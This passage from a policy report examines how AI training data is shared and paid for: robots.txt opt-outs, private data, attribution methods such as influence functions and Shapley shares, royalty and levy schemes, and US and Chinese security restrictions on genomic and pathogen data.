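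*How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* finds that the odds of sharing data were nearly ten times higher in journals that required it than in journals with no policy. In journals that only encouraged sharing, authors shared about as often as in those with no policy. Even under a blanket requirement, only 14 of 29 papers made data available. Authors who promise data on request share even less often. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* cites a study of 1,792 papers that made this offer, in which 93% of authors refused or didn't reply.

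Norms also make a large difference. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* reports that 91.5% of a sample of University of Edinburgh bioscience papers from 2023 shared at least some data. In an international sample of circadian neuroscience and mental health papers from the same year, 8% did. *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?* finds that sharing is most common where funders and journals enforce explicit rules, but notes that researchers who were already willing to share may choose those funders and journals.

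So a funder's rule works best when it is compulsory and enforced, and when people in the field already share. AI companies don't depend on research grants, and *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes growing secrecy about how these companies train their most advanced models. Governments have far more influence over public hospitals, universities and broadcasters, which they fund.

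### Web text and the crawlers

Developers have already copied much of the web, and blocking a crawler now does not remove those copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl was not allowed to crawl as of August 2025.

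Site owners mostly state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. *terms.txt* (2026) calls it a preference signal that people are using as if it were a licensing system. The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues of the sites that supplied the text in three training collections. It found that in the year to April 2024, the share of that text restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to over 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites.

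Newer counts cover many more sites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026.

| Year | Sites | Share restricting AI crawlers or training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The 2,000 sites with the most text in the three collections | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues, cited by Lawenda |
| 2024 | Random sample of sites in the same collections | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues, cited by Lawenda |
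| 2025 | World's 1,000 most visited sites | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2025 | World's million most visited sites | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2026 | 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites | 0.7% to 3.8%, depending on the country | Lawenda |

The low figures for 2026 don't mean that restrictions are disappearing. Lawenda counted mostly ordinary sites, which restrict AI far less often than large, professionally run ones. Lawenda also took the list of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out many that block its crawler. A check against a random sample of registered Slovak domains suggested that the list missed about a third of Slovakia's opt-outs.

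Website owners often did not choose the opt-out themselves. A single platform's default setting produced about three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. When a vendor switches the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have one, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on themselves. The organisers of a pool could therefore reach thousands of sites by negotiating with one platform. But EU law treats an opt-out as the rightsholder's decision, and it is doubtful that an owner who never looked at the setting has made that decision.

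Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. It is less clear whether AI agents, which browse on a user's behalf, do the same. According to *Anumati* (2026), a 2025 survey of 30 agents found only 6 with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt. Blocked text can also enter training data if a chatbot fetches a page for a user and its maker later trains on the conversation.

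Among news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with under 4% of those rated low. The share of text from highly rated outlets in FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. AI blocking began only in 2023, so it may not explain the whole fall. The share of FineWeb that scores well for educational quality rose, so developers seem to be losing reliable journalism more than good educational text.

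### Data that companies and institutions hold

Publishers of licensed works can still exclude developers from new material. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to licensing deals. But the price a publisher can charge depends on what others give away. *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, from Data Leverage Newsletter, gives the example of Wikipedia, which undercut commercial encyclopaedias.

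The newsletter also argues that AI companies have a reason to want stricter rules, because rivals can train on their models' answers. In its hypothetical example, new rules make a company pay $3 billion for data but save it $5 billion in contracts it would have lost to a copied model. This assumes the rules would stop the copying, including by foreign competitors, which would be difficult.

The largest unused stock of data is private. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) puts the biggest known training set at about 180 terabytes, and all the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes, a billion times more. Bytes are a poor measure of usefulness, since video takes up far more of them than text and many files are duplicates. IFP argues more convincingly that owners don't sell because each buyer gets a perfect copy and may become a competitor, so large technology companies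 mostly keep their data for themselves.

Records of how people use AI products are especially unlike weather data. When a user corrects a chatbot, only its maker learns from the correction, and sharing the record would help a rival improve. National weather services had less reason to withhold data from one another, because each mainly served its own country. Usage records may also contain medical questions or confidential work information.

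Sensor data varies more. A manufacturer's readings from its own machines are a competitive asset. River gauge readings are much like weather data, because a downstream country needs upstream readings to predict floods. But the upstream country may need little data from downstream, so it might want payment or something else in return.

Hospitals need one another's data most for rare diseases, because each hospital sees only a few patients. They can restrict access to their records, but there are many hospitals, and a leak could harm patients. Speech recordings are also sensitive because a voice can identify its speaker. A broadcaster or community that holds the only good recordings in its language has bargaining power, at least until somebody copies them.

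### Can developers make their own data?

In 2024 Hausenloy and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could exhaust suitable public data between 2026 and 2032 if their use of it kept growing. If so, holders of private data should be able to ask for more in return. But developers can also train on synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates.

IFP dismisses synthetic data as a compressed form of the data behind it. This fairly describes a model paraphrasing its own training text, and Hausenloy and colleagues also point to research on "model collapse", where models deteriorate after training on other models' output. The description fits less well where something outside the model can check the result. A Go program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and computers can similarly test code and mathematical proofs. IFP also warned that AI progress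 might stagnate without access to much more data, and since then models have kept improving quickly.

Generated text cannot show what the air pressure over the Congo was this morning, or how a particular tumour responded to a drug. Even ERA5's estimates are least reliable where readings are few. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for web text than for health records, sensor readings or speech in a language that few people have recorded.

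### Which kinds resemble which regime

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and those for speech are the least certain.

| Kind of training data | Mutual need | Exclusion | Tracing | Concentration | Low sensitivity | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Low | Low | Low | Low | Mixed | Genetic sequences from nature in open databases |
| Licensed works | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Mostly | ECMWF's forecasts when it sold them |
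| Health records | Medium, high for rare diseases | High | Medium | Low | No | Human genomes under controlled access |
| Speech in less-resourced languages | Medium | High until copied | Low | Varies | Mixed | Virus samples early in an outbreak |
| Environmental sensor data | High | High | Medium | Medium | Mostly | Weather observations |
| Companies' industrial sensor data | Low | High | Medium | Medium | No, commercially | Celera's genome database |
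| Records of AI product use | Low | High | Medium | High | No | Celera's genome database |

Celera is an imperfect precedent for the last two because its customers knew the public project would soon release the same genes, whereas no public project is about to release a rival set of chatbot conversations.

Many writers and publishers would reject the comparison, because an AI system that learns from a newspaper may take away its readers, whereas a weather station loses nothing when a forecast improves. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025, which found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when it didn't. The summaries may not account for the whole gap, because Pew worked out who had seen one by running the searches again later, and people may ask different kinds of question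 when summaries appear. AI summaries also draw on pages found at the time of the search, not only on training. Still, writers and publishers have reason to fear being replaced, and mutual need can't hold a regime together if one side expects the other to put it out of business.

Older regimes had some of this rivalry too. For example, technology companies used ERA5 to compete with ECMWF. But ECMWF had the skill to build its own AI model, and governments paid most of its costs, while a local newspaper has neither advantage. The objection is therefore strong for news, books and music, where the model may compete with the people who supplied the data, but much weaker for flood gauges and hospital scans, where the providers would use the model themselves.

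## Can payment follow what a model learned from?

A newspaper that expects a chatbot to take away its readers may still supply its articles if the developer pays enough. The developer could pay each provider according to how much that provider's data improved the model. It could instead buy licences at a price both sides agree on before training. Or it could pay a levy on its revenue or profit, like the one for the Cali Fund.

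Payment by contribution sounds the fairest, but somebody would have to work out what the model learned from each source.

### Estimating the influence of one example

Data attribution methods try to trace a model's output to the training data that influenced it. Suppose a model trained on a million articles correctly answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. To find out how much one article mattered, a researcher could remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Testing every article this way would take a million training runs, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls such exact calculation infeasible.

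Researchers therefore estimate. The best-known estimates, influence functions, predict how the model's answer would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example and q is the answer that the researcher wants to explain. Each g is a list of numbers, one for every parameter in the model, showing how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error on the text. If z and q call for similar changes, learning z probably helped the model with q, and the score is high. H adjusts for parameters that can change a lot without much effect on the model. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would contain a billion billion numbers. Researchers therefore use simplified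 versions or leave it out.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers rarely train a model for that long. Another limitation is that it estimates the effect of each example separately. Removing one of a thousand articles about Warsaw may change nothing, even though removing all of them could leave the model unable to answer questions about the city. This matters for payment because a publisher usually supplies thousands of articles.

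### How accurate are the estimates?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the examples a model learned from. They chose something a model could learn, such as a fact or a grammar rule, and identified every sentence in the training data that contained it. They then trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model learned the fact or rule, an influence function should give those sentences high scores.

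Three methods were tested on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or the grammar in question. The results also varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had to learn.

The evidence on larger models is less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. In another study they cite, an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence function at finding text that stated a fact. That comparison is a little unfair to the influence function, since a model may have learned the fact from other text. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent studies in which the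 estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing data or changing its weight.

Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares its estimates with the results of 100 training runs, each on a random half of the data. This is practical for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but no developer is likely to train a leading model 100 times to settle a dispute over royalties. Even calculating the scores takes so much computing that Sindlinger and colleagues worked with a sample of 5 million sentences instead of scoring everything.

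Duplicated material makes attribution less accurate, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). This is a problem for publishers, because many websites carry the same news agency reports and repeat one another's facts.

Attribution can also be manipulated. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about a dataset's influence. A contract could prevent this by naming the method in advance, though providers might then learn to write text that scores well on it.

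### Sharing the credit for overlapping data

Even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about how to divide the money. The usual proposal, which the economist Lloyd Shapley made in 1953, is to pay each contributor the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose two news archives, A and B, cover mostly the same events. A model trained on either one is worth $80 million, and a model trained on both is worth $90 million. A contributes $80 million if it is added first, but only $10 million if it is added after B. A's share is the average of the two, $45 million. B's share is the same, so the shares add up to the model's full value.

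But neither archive could get $45 million by bargaining on its own. If A withdraws, the developer still has a model worth $80 million, so it loses only $10 million and has no reason to pay A more than that. The same is true of B. A share that most people would call fair is therefore more than four times what either archive could demand.

The table shows this and two variations, in millions of dollars.

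| Rule | A receives | B receives | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets what its withdrawal would cost | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Shapley shares for the data alone | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Shapley shares, with the developer as a contributor | 16.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Shapley shares for the data alone, with B entered twice | 33.3 | 56.7 | 0 |

The third rule is more realistic, because an archive can't be used to answer questions until somebody pays for computers and engineers. Each archive's share falls by almost two thirds but is still more than it could get by threatening to leave. Under the last rule, B enters an exact copy of its archive under another name and gains nearly $12 million at A's expense without improving the model, so anyone who pays Shapley shares has to look for copies.

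The calculation also grows quickly with the number of data providers. With 20 providers there are over a million combinations of data to value, and with 60, more than a billion billion. Researchers can work from a sample of combinations, but this adds another layer of estimates.

The archives would do much better by bargaining together. If both withdraw, the developer loses the whole $90 million. Website owners can't make that threat because they have no forum for bargaining together.

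### Basecamp Research

Basecamp Research, a London start-up, says it already pays by contribution. It collects DNA from soil, ice and seawater around the world and trains AI models on it to design medicines. The company told Fortune that it has paid royalties to 60 organisations in 21 countries since 2023 (Goldman (2026), in *Could data from 100 million species help cure disease?*).

Basecamp signs a benefit-sharing agreement before it takes samples and links every data point to that agreement and to the landowner's consent, according to a press release from Basecamp Research (2024). Goldman writes that the company also measures how much each sample contributes to later results and divides the royalties accordingly, but does not explain how the measurement works.

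The early royalties were probably the easiest to calculate. Basecamp based its first payments on revenue from clients who used its database, for example to develop enzymes that break down plastic. If a client picks a particular enzyme from the database, the record shows where it came from. But a model that designs a new protein may have learned from millions of sequences, which gives Basecamp the same attribution problem as the maker of a chatbot. Basecamp has promised to pay in those cases too. *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* (Riddle, Sterling and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2024 agreement with Cameroon, which includes royalties for training AI models.

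These payments have had little independent checking. Riddle and colleagues based their account on information from the collaborators themselves. Costa Rica's biodiversity commission gave Basecamp an award for its benefit-sharing, which is encouraging but doesn't amount to an audit. The starting date is also slightly unclear, because Basecamp's August 2024 release described that year's royalties, to 37 communities and organisations in 13 countries, as the first wave.

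Both the release and the Fortune article give the number of recipients but not the total paid to them. In the Royal Society of Biology's *Feeding the machine*, Basecamp says it has invested millions of dollars in partnerships, but that figure is separate from royalties. Investors put $140 million into the company in September 2026, at a valuation it called "very close" to $1 billion (Ingham (2026), in *Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA*). Without the royalty total, outsiders can't tell whether providers receive a meaningful share.

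Some providers have apparently received no royalties yet. *Planetary Bioinformatics Breaking Through Biology's Data Wall on Earth* (2025), an abstract of the company's own research, describes collection in 26 countries and autonomous regions. By the following year, organisations in 21 countries had been paid. Payment by contribution should produce this gap because some samples will never be useful, so a community can agree to all the terms and still earn nothing.

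The ETC Group, which campaigns against corporate control of biotechnology, is much more critical. In *AI's Large Looting Models?*, a study for the group, Thomas doubts that local communities fully understand what they are handing over. The doubt is reasonable, but it isn't a finding, because the study lists interviews with industry and scientific figures and none with the communities. Thomas also argues that sequences become untraceable inside an AI model, which makes benefit-sharing nearly impossible. That is too strong for Basecamp, which knows what it put into its models. But Basecamp calculates the royalties it owes, and outsiders can't check its calculations.

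Better accounting would not satisfy Thomas, who objects to companies turning shared natural heritage into private databases and wants governments to reject the large-scale use of AI to redesign living things.

Few other developers could copy Basecamp, because they lack its records. *Benefit sharing* notes that most sequences in open databases don't list a country of origin. Users might also value better records. In a survey that Riddle and colleagues cite, researchers said they would spend an average of 2.5% of a hypothetical research budget on access to sequence data, and more if its provenance was clear and Indigenous communities had consented. These answers may overstate what researchers would actually pay, since people tend to be more generous when the money isn't real.

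Variant Bio, which studies human DNA to develop drugs, avoids measuring each community's contribution. It has pledged 4% of its yearly revenue to the communities that supply DNA and health information, and 4% of its equity value if another company buys it or it goes public. The communities divide this money equally, so one whose DNA leads to a successful drug gets no more than the others. Each community can check its share against the company's accounts. Variant Bio also spends 10% of each study's budget, up to $100,000, on immediate local needs, whether or not a drug ever reaches the market. In Madagascar, this paid for a new village water pump and school roofs.

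### Paying for permission

A licence avoids the need for attribution because the parties fix a price without knowing what the model will learn. That price may have little to do with the data's contribution.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors. This came to about $3,000, before legal fees, for each of roughly 480,000 books, regardless of how well the book had sold.

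Anthropic paid the $3,000 to settle the remaining claims, which concerned its pirated copies, though people often cite the figure as a price for training data. The court had already found the training itself to be fair use. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, so the sum mostly reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial. The settlement covered past conduct and did not license future training. Under the fair use ruling, a developer could buy a printed book, scan it and train on it for little more than the cover price.

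The settlement also left out many foreign authors, because a book qualified only if somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Most countries don't require registration for copyright, so many publishers abroad never register their books. A French novelist whose book was in the pirated collection could have received nothing while an American with a similar book qualified for $3,000.

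Publishers can also sell licences voluntarily, but they then face the same problem as archives A and B, each of which has little bargaining power because the other's data is nearly as good. A collecting society sells licences on behalf of many rightsholders, so it can bargain for all of them at once. It works best if few rightsholders stay outside it.

India's government has considered making such a licence compulsory. In December 2025 a committee of its industry department proposed a blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Authors and publishers could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their AI systems to a single non-profit body, which would distribute it to rightsholders. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

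Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and wanted developers to be free to train without payment unless a rightsholder opted out. The department took comments on the proposal into early 2026, and Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before developers owed anything.

The Indian proposal is legally a licence but works much like a levy, because a developer's payment depends on its revenue, not on which works it used. Developers would not have to negotiate with millions of people, and writers would not have to sue one company at a time. But writers would lose the right to refuse to have their work used for training, even if they fear that a model will replace them, and some value that right more than the royalty.

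### Community licences

Some African researchers have written licences whose terms depend on who the user is. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which legal scholars at the University of Pretoria helped to develop, lets users in developing countries use a dataset on roughly the usual open terms. Users in richer countries must give something back, though not necessarily money.

The Esethu Framework takes a similar approach to speech and text in African languages. Its developers tried it on a collection of isiXhosa speech. African organisations can use the data for free, while companies from elsewhere pay for commercial use. The income is meant to fund more recordings.

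Neither licence is open by the OECD's definition, because both impose more on some users than on others. Their supporters would answer that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. A start-up in Johannesburg and a large American company can both download a speech dataset for free, but only the American company can afford to train a leading model on it.

Such licences suit speech better than web text, because a developer may have no other source of good recordings. They share GISAID's weakness, which is that they bind only those who accept them. If a user passes the recordings on, the community has to show that a developer trained on them, and attribution methods are not yet good enough to help much. A foreign company might also try to get the data through an African partner.

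### Charging a share of revenue

The Cali Fund's rates, 0.1% of revenue or 1% of profit, show how much the choice of base matters for a levy. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $500 million in profit would pay $10 million at the revenue rate or $5 million at the profit rate. If it made a loss the next year on the same revenue, it would still pay $10 million at the revenue rate but nothing at the profit rate.

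A charge on profit suits AI badly, because a developer can use enormous amounts of data while spending so much on computers that it loses money for years. A charge on revenue would give data providers a steadier income. Developers could object that they would owe money before making a profit, but an exemption for small companies would protect most start-ups.

Neither base covers a developer that gives its model away. Companies that build products on the model might pay instead, if the rules count them as users of the original training data.

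The Cali rates would also produce little for each provider. $10 million divided among the 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement comes to about $21 a book. A 0.1% rate would raise $1.5 billion only if AI companies had combined revenue of $1.5 trillion. Variant Bio's 4% would raise $400 million from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but Variant Bio promised that rate to people who supply its most important data directly. A developer could fairly object to paying 4% to every group that supplied a small part of its data.

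A July commentary from the South Centre (2026) proposes basing payment for genetic sequences on economic rent, the extra profit a company makes while its patent keeps competitors out. Companies would pay the most on their most profitable drugs and nothing on failed ones. But the extra profit only becomes clear when the patent expires and competitors arrive, so governments would have to estimate it for years beforehand. Many AI developers rely more on secrecy and expensive computers than on patents, so their extra profit would be even harder to identify.

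The Cali Fund faces a dispute over who uses digital sequence information. *Navigating COP16's digital sequence information outcomes* notes that the term may cover protein structures as well as DNA. A levy on AI developers would at least avoid this kind of dispute, because they all use training data, but few would pay unless governments made the levy compulsory.

### Who would collect, and who would receive?

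A national tax office could collect the levy from any company that sells AI services in its country, wherever the company is based. This uses the same leverage as refusing to register a vaccine whose maker has not signed with the WHO, but it is easier to carry out because the government can fine the company without keeping the product from anyone. The levy may still provoke retaliation. The United States has threatened tariffs against several European countries that taxed the local revenue of large technology companies.

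National collection also suits a cross-border pool poorly, because each country can keep the money it collects. France might collect $50 million from AI companies without having to send any of it to the Kenyan hospital or Brazilian newspaper whose data the companies used. The countries with the largest markets would collect the most, and they are mostly not the countries that complain about supplying data without reward.

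An international fund could correct this, but a company might then owe money to several funds for the same product. For genetic data, *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks* proposes that four UN forums each keep their own fund, with a payment to any one of them meeting a company's obligations to all four. The company would pay a share of its total sales, and nobody would calculate how much of a product came from each source. The funds would need similar rates, or companies would all pay into the cheapest one.

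Agreeing on who should receive the money is harder, because a levy separates what a company pays from whose data it used. If the fund paid by the amount of data supplied, people could collect more by submitting copies or machine-generated text. Equal payments to every rightsholder would be simple, but each could cost more to administer than the $21 it delivered. The fund could instead pay institutions for broad purposes, as the Cali Fund plans to do with conservation, but then a journalist whose articles improved a model might receive nothing.

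Spending the levy on new data would give developers a better reason to support it. The money could pay for speech recordings in languages that companies neglect, or for weather balloons in the Congo Basin. But this would do little for writers who want compensation for work developers have already used, and a government could not spend the same money on both.

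## When do governments close shared data for security reasons?

Governments refuse to release some data under any terms because they fear what others could do with it. A foreign power could exploit data about a population, or a rival country's companies could use shared data to gain a competitive advantage. Some data could also help a person in any country cause serious harm.

In a fact sheet on its 2025 data rule, the US Department of Justice argues that hostile governments can buy Americans' health, financial and location records and study them for habits and money troubles. An official with a security clearance and gambling debts would be easy to blackmail. According to SecurityWeek, the department also fears that these governments could use the records to find and intimidate dissidents, journalists and academics.

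The department adds that bulk data could help such governments build AI that threatens national security. America's National Counterintelligence and Security Center made a more commercial argument in 2021, warning that large genetic datasets could help Chinese firms overtake American ones in biotechnology. It also complained that China let foreigners see little of its own data. Chinese analysts defend their country's latest export controls on similar grounds in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), saying that China must stop core technologies from leaking abroad. A country that shares data still has it, but sharing can help rivals catch up, which worries governments that care mainly about staying ahead.

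Fears that data could help someone cause harm are mostly about dangerous viruses. These fears depend more on what the data contains than on who receives it, so barring particular countries does little to address them.

### The US rule on bulk data

The Justice Department's rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025 and names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also covers companies that these countries own or control and people who mainly live there (NYU, *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Foreign Access to Americans’ Sensitive Data*, 2025).

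American companies may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to any of these countries. The companies may give suppliers, employees and investors from these countries access to some of it under federal security requirements, but not to bulk human genomes or similar biological data. Their contracts with other foreign buyers must also ban resale to these countries.

Data counts as bulk once it covers more than a set number of people, and the number is lower for more sensitive data. An American firm could therefore license chest scans from 5,000 patients to a company in Beijing, but not genomes from 150 people. Removing names makes no difference, because the department thinks a determined government could often work out who the people are.

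In one of the rule's worked examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce those records when prompted. If the company knowingly licenses the chatbot to a buyer the rule covers, it has given that buyer access to the records. A model that can't reproduce its training data would seem to fall outside the rule. The 1995 weather agreement used much the same test for products made from restricted data.

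### The NIH's bar on six countries

The rule exempts much federally funded research so that several agencies don't restrict the same project at once. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes in *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) that the president's order instead directed the main research agencies to consider their own limits.

The NIH set its own limits after that February 2024 order. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the same six countries lost access to its controlled-access archives on 4 April 2025. The ban applies to any amount of data, so a hospital in Shanghai can't get even one record. Because it depends on where the institution is, a Chinese scientist at a German university can apparently still apply.

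The ban covers 21 databases, according to a news report that the University of Marburg reproduced as *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). The ban also stopped projects outside the six countries that used the databases and had collaborators in those countries. In September 2025 the NIH extended its restrictions to human tissue and other samples whose collection or use it funds (NIH, 2025).

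### China's rules

China's 2019 regulations bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic material or data by themselves. They must work with a Chinese partner, usually on a government-approved project. The partner must notify the government before it gives data to foreigners, and must file a copy. Rules from July 2023 require a security review for genome data on more than 500 people, and for data on certain families and regions.

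In March 2024, China's internet regulator relaxed the export rules that cover personal data in general. The table compares the thresholds for each country's main restrictions. China counts exports from 1 January each year for everything except genomes, and the United States counts over the previous 12 months.

| Kind of data | United States: ban or security requirements, for six countries | China: security review, for any foreign country |
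|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people | More than 500 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data | More than 1,000 people | 10,000 people or more |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices | 10,000 people or more |
| Health or financial records | More than 10,000 people | 10,000 people or more |
| Less sensitive personal data, such as linked names and device numbers | More than 100,000 people | 1 million people or more |

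China also requires a review before anyone exports "important data", whatever the quantity. Officials apply this label to data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. China protects "core data" even more strictly. In weather policy, the same term refers to data that countries must give away.

### Do China's new AI controls cover datasets?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, concerning large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部 (2026)). Datasets are not among these categories, but older rules already govern their export.

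The draft affects data indirectly, through the models that developers train on it. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, it would ban the export of models trained on core data and require a licence for models trained on important data, however small the model. Other models would need a licence if they took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

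A small diagnostic model could need an export licence if officials classed the hospital records used to train it as important data. Hospitals could not avoid this by training the model jointly without exchanging records, because they would still send the model abroad.

The draft has wide exceptions. Foreigners could still use restricted models over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Exports of restricted technology for joint research using foreign resources, or for public health emergencies, would get nearly automatic licences (Xinhua). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the ministries finish the list, exporters only have to register. Two AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with their releases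 within a week.

### Grading biological data by hazard

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. At a 50th-anniversary meeting in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological weapons.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that sort biological data into five levels according to how much it would help an AI model learn what makes a virus dangerous. The vast majority of data would fall into the lowest level and stay unrestricted. At the next level, archives would manage access and log who used what. At the upper levels, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing facility and could take out only checked results.

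The scheme would cover only new data. An independent board would define the levels, and its rules would bind companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the NIH's data access committees as an example to avoid, because they can take months to decide and applicants have little chance of overturning a refusal.

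The scheme would restrict more data than the phrase "narrow subset" suggests. Its first restricted level would include ordinary genetic sequences from viruses that infect people, animals and plants. GenBank would have to start identifying people who want new sequences of this kind, or leave those sequences to another archive. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a virus causing a significant outbreak, but an unfamiliar sequence can be most useful before anyone knows an outbreak has begun.

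### Leaving data out of models

Some developers have themselves excluded data they considered too risky. The makers of ESM3, an AI model of proteins, and Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did poorly on some tasks involving viruses. This supports the view that restricting data can limit a model's abilities, but those abilities can also be useful for research on vaccines and treatments.

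Leaving data out of training offers less protection when the developer publishes the model and the missing data is available elsewhere, because others can train the model further on that data. Some of the researchers who proposed the five-level scheme tested this with Evo 2 and found that further training partly reversed the effect of leaving data out. Developers who publish their models therefore depend on what the archives release. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that there would be less reason to worry about open models if archives controlled the riskiest data.

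The paper proposing these data levels acknowledges that they rest on early evidence. It assumes that a model learns a dangerous property mainly from data about that property, but some models have made good predictions from sequences alone. If that turns out to be common, restricting only the upper levels would achieve less than intended.

### What closing data costs, and whether it works

An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was ending any remaining projects in the six countries (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). Scientists in China had heavily used one of the databases, which holds cancer statistics. Genetics and cancer experts predicted in Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* that important collaborations would suffer.

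These reports name the affected projects and databases but don't measure the research lost. An earlier episode gives a rough idea of the possible damage. In 2018 the NIH began investigating scientists over undisclosed foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues tracked more than 113,000 US scientists for a 2024 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and found that those who had worked with scientists in China became less productive than those who had worked with scientists in other countries. Closing a database may have different effects, because it doesn't frighten people as an investigation does. But Celera's fairly mild restrictions on its gene data also held back later research.

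Supporters of the ban can reply that patients who gave DNA for medical research did not agree to let a hostile government hold it. This is a serious objection to sharing, but the NIH could have partly addressed it by letting scientists in the six countries use the records on a secure platform without downloading them. The thefts from UK Biobank show that this approach has limits.

Restrictions may also provoke more restrictions. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that Washington may soon answer China's draft with its own measures, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the draft targets no particular country. China's genetic rules are six years older than the US bar, and American officials had complained about them, so it is hard to say who is retaliating against whom.

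Critics can also point out that closing an archive does not remove existing copies. Researchers in the six countries had downloaded NIH data for years, and the NIH cannot reliably confirm that they deleted everything. How much this matters depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. A person's location history from 2024 soon loses much of its value to a spy, but their genome will be the same in 2050. The rule on commercial data will therefore probably remain more effective for location and financial records than the NIH's bar is for genomes already copied.

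Bloomfield and colleagues argue that most of the hazardous biological data that matters has yet to be produced. The relevant experiments are expensive and need expertise, while computing power and code are easy to get, so it makes sense to control new data. This is the strongest argument for closing data on security grounds, provided that the restricted levels stay small. As they concede, the controls would also need every country with major biology laboratories to adopt similar rules, because an archive abroad could publish what an American one withholds.

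### What a data pool could do

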